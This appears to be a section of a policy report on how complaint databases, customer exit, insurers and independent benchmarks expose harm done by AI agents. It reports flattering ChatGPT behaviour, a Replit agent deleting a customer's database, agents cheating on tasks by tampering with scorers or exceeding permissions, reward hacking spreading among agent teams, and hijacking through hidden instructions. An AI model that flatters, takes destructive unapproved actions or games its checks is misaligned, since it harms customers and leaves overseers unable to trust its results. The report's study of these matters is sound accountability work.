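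User satisfaction can also mislead a developer. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Small trials had suggested that users liked the new version, although some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had also begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later said this had weakened its existing protection against flattery. After the release, people posted absurd examples of ChatGPT's praise online, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. Public complaints worked quickly because anyone could recognise the fault in a screenshot.

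### How many complaints never arrive

Drug regulators have collected reports of side effects for decades, and researchers have measured how many side effects go unreported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, searched for studies that compared the reactions found by intensive data collection with those reported to the authorities. The 37 studies they found, from 12 countries, gave 43 estimates. The median estimate was that 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

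Even severe harm can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels away. Canada had 674 cases in six years, and its national monitoring programme received reports of only 4%. But an Australian hospital reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions to drugs, so low reporting is not inevitable.

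These figures show why we can't reliably estimate total harm by multiplying a complaint count. If an agency receives 300 complaints and 94% of cases go unreported, there were about 5,000 cases. If 82% go unreported, there were about 1,700, and if 98% do, there were 15,000. Victims of AI agents may report even less often. Many drug reactions reach a doctor, who knows what the patient took and where to send a report, but someone harmed by a stranger's agent may not know what caused the harm or where to report it.

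Drug regulators can still find dangerous drugs in such incomplete data because they compare proportions as well as totals. Suppose investigators made the same comparison for AI agents and found that 5% of complaints about one agent (50 of 1,000) concerned messages sent to the wrong person, compared with 1% (200 of 20,000) for all other agents. The first agent's share would be five times as high, and that ratio would not change if 94% of every kind of complaint were missing. The ratio would mislead investigators, however, if a news story had prompted people to complain about that agent and that fault. The method also works only when complaints name the agent, which outside victims often cannot do.

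### Whether complaints lead to enforcement

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates American lenders, credit bureaus and debt collectors, publishes a large database of complaints. Littwin (2016) describes such complaints as a valuable source for an agency's rules and enforcement, but cautions that they are not a random sample. People are more likely to complain if they know about the agency, have time to write and expect an answer.

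The number of complaints in a category is a poor predictor of how often the CFPB sues companies in that category. *Analyzing 10 Years of CFPB Enforcement Activity*, by the consulting firm Ankura, found that more than half of nearly 4 million complaints concerned credit reporting and similar records, but that category accounted for only 2% of the bureau's litigation. Debt relief accounted for more than 20% of its federal court cases.

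Ankura's comparison does not show that complaints are useless for choosing whom to investigate. Officials might ignore the total number of complaints in a category but look closely at a company whose complaints suddenly double. A better test would check whether the CFPB later sued companies with an unusual rise in complaints more often than similar companies without one. Even then, the rise may have helped cause the lawsuits as well as predicted them, because officials read the complaints.

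Publishing complaints can also help other customers leave. In *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection*, Yiwei Dou and Yongoh Roh found that after the CFPB made mortgage complaints public, banks with more complaints in a local market had a larger fall in mortgage applications there. One borrower cannot easily tell whether a bank regularly treats people badly or made a single mistake, but a public database lets borrowers learn from each other's experiences. A similar database for AI agents would help most if it named the model and version as well as the company.

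### Official complaints about AI

American agencies have begun to count complaints that mention AI, but the counts provide little information about agents. *Wired* obtained the 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT that the Federal Trade Commission received between early 2023 and August 2025, a small number given that ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. Many were about ordinary problems such as cancelling a subscription, but a few people complained that ChatGPT had encouraged delusions in them or a relative.

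The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center added a section on AI to its report for 2025. Of about a million complaints, more than 22,000 had some connection to AI, and these complaints involved losses of about $893 million. Most were reports of fraud in which the victim suspected that a criminal had used AI, for example to imitate a relative's voice. Victims are less likely to suspect AI when the imitation is good, so the count probably misses many of the most skilful frauds.

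Neither count separates harm caused by someone else's agent from other harm. The CFPB's form sorts complaints by financial product and problem. The man in the debt-collection example could use it, because its debt-collection section covers collectors who contact an employer or discuss a debt with a third party. The form would record the firm's name and what happened to him, but has no category for whether an agent sent the email.

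The EU's AI Act is more open to outsiders. Anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to a national authority, whether or not they used the system. But the complaint must concern a breach of the Act, and sending a harmful email might not breach it.

It would help if existing complaint forms also asked whether the person suspects that an AI agent was involved, whether they were its user, and whether they still have the message or transaction record. Many people would answer "don't know" to the first question, but officials could still use the saved message to investigate.

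### Complaints that AI writes

Weixin Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI had helped write about 18% of the text in complaints to the CFPB by late 2024. For *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, they analysed 687,241 complaints, comparing word frequencies before and after ChatGPT's release with those in AI-generated text. Their method estimates a share for the whole collection and cannot reliably show whether AI wrote a particular complaint.

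Using AI to write complaints may benefit people with genuine grievances. Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and Jiwoong Shin studied more than a million complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and found that companies were more likely to offer relief when the writer appeared to have used AI. The researchers tried to account for possible differences between people who use AI and those who don't, such as education. Clearer writing is a plausible explanation, and it would matter most to people who struggle to write a formal letter.

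Complaints to the CFPB roughly doubled in 2025, to 6.6 million, according to *The State of Complaints* (2026) by Rulebase, a software vendor. That one-year total exceeds the nearly 4 million complaints in Ankura's ten-year analysis. Rulebase's figures do not show how much of the rise came from AI, and credit-repair companies were sending disputes in bulk long before ChatGPT. Companies responded to 99.7% of the complaints, but only 0.8% of complainants received money back.

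Software projects offer clearer evidence that AI-written reports can bury useful ones. The volunteers who maintain curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data, paid outsiders for reports of security flaws. In July 2025, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were worthless AI-written text. Only about 5% of the year's reports had identified a genuine flaw, a much lower share than in earlier years. The project stopped paying for reports in January 2026. Most complaint forms offer no payment, so people have less reason to send bad reports through them. AI also helped careful researchers find real flaws in curl. In September 2025, one sent Stenberg a long list of possible bugs found with AI tools, and the project fixed dozens of them.

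AI-written text also makes organised campaigns harder for agencies to spot. Officials used to look for the same paragraph in hundreds of letters, but a person can now have AI rewrite one false complaint 500 times, and the results will look like they came from 500 independent victims. Agencies could ask for outside evidence that is harder to produce in bulk, such as the original email with its routing data or a transaction number that a bank could confirm. They could then sort complaints by whether they can verify this evidence instead of by how well the complaints are written. But some genuine victims would have no such evidence.

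### Whether customers left after the disclosures of 2026

Little public evidence shows whether customers left OpenAI or Anthropic because of the break-ins the companies disclosed in 2026. A fast-growing company can lose many customers without outsiders noticing. If its customer base normally grows by 10% a month and an incident drives away 2%, it still grows by about 8%, which outsiders cannot distinguish from an ordinary slow month.

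Customers also had weak reasons to leave. The break-ins happened in testing, so the service they paid for had not got worse. Someone who left OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident would have found similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. Customers who left the companies that disclosed the most would also have rewarded any rival that had never searched its logs. Market exit can therefore discourage companies from looking for incidents, unless every company has the same duty to look and report.

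People do leave over things they can see. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon, and US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in a day, according to the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower. These users objected to a public decision, which nobody had to detect. The one-day rise also does not show how many subscribers left for good.

The Replit agent's deletion of a database was a fairer test, because the harm was visible, well publicised and done to a paying customer. Less than two months later, in September 2025, Replit raised $250 million at a valuation of $3 billion and reported that its annualised revenue had reached $150 million. Some customers may have left, but customers and investors as a whole did not abandon the company. Complaining achieved more than leaving, because within days of the complaint Replit promised to better separate customers'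 test and live databases.

### What insurers have excluded

Insurers have a stronger reason than most customers to care whether an agent harms strangers, because they pay when a stranger successfully sues the operator. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. A debt-collection firm whose policy had this exclusion might itself have to pay for its agent's false accusation.

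In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from business policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous losses from one AI provider's mistake.

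These exclusions came before the break-ins of summer 2026, so the break-ins did not prompt them. They also reveal little about which agents are dangerous, because an insurer that excludes all AI treats careful and careless operators alike. Prices would be more informative. If cover for one model cost three times as much as cover for another, buyers could see that insurers expected more claims from the first.

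A few insurers have begun to sell cover for AI itself. Since 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London have offered policies developed by the start-up Armilla, which cover legal claims from customers or third parties after an AI tool performs worse than expected. Another start-up, AIUC, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and audits. An insurer can demand tests and logs before it agrees to cover an operator, which an outside victim cannot do. But the insurer's claims data will include only harm that somebody noticed and traced, so it will charge too little for agents that do untraceable harm.

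### Cheating rates that buyers can compare

Independent tests could give buyers some of the information they cannot get from using an agent. Most published safety data comes from developers' own tests, but in December 2026 Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results for many developers' models. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scorer or doing things they had no permission to do. It covers 20 models, including these six.

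| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A company choosing an agent could not have learned this from its own use, because an agent that cheats successfully appears to have done the job. Models from the same developer also differed, so brand is a poor guide. Customers who buy an agent from another operator would need to know which model and version it runs on.

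InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, reports that Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes developers will start a "race to the top" on safety. That will happen only if buyers care about the results. A developer that spends money on making its agent honest gains no sales if buyers cannot tell that agent from a dishonest one, and published fraud rates let them do so. The rates help outside victims less, because the debt-collection firm chooses the model and may care more about price.

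The rates are also less precise than they look. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, and Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for that score. Small gaps near the top of the ranking may be due to chance, although chance could not explain the gap between 4.1% and 62.8%. Each figure is also an average over 25 scenarios. A model could score 4% by cheating occasionally in all of them, or by cheating every time in one and never in the other 24. The second model would serve most buyers very well, but it would be a terrible choice for anyone whose work resembled that one scenario. Gray Swan publishes results by type of environment, which helps buyers check for this.

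An agent that rarely cheats can still be unsafe in other ways. Google's newest models were among the best on a different Gray Swan test, which measures whether hidden instructions in a document or web page can hijack an agent. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check its scenarios.

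Other tests have found very different rates of cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 22 models on hacking exercises and found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts. An earlier audit of the same kind of exercise found it in only 3.4%. The models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% honestly, so a buyer who relied on the pass rate would have overestimated their ability. Strict warnings reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% but increased it in four models. An operator's instructions can therefore matter as much as its choice of model.

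Agents may also behave differently in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% cheated if they saw that the teammate's cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's attempt, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that plans to run agents in teams would need test results for teams, because an agent's score when tested alone could greatly understate how often it cheats in a group.
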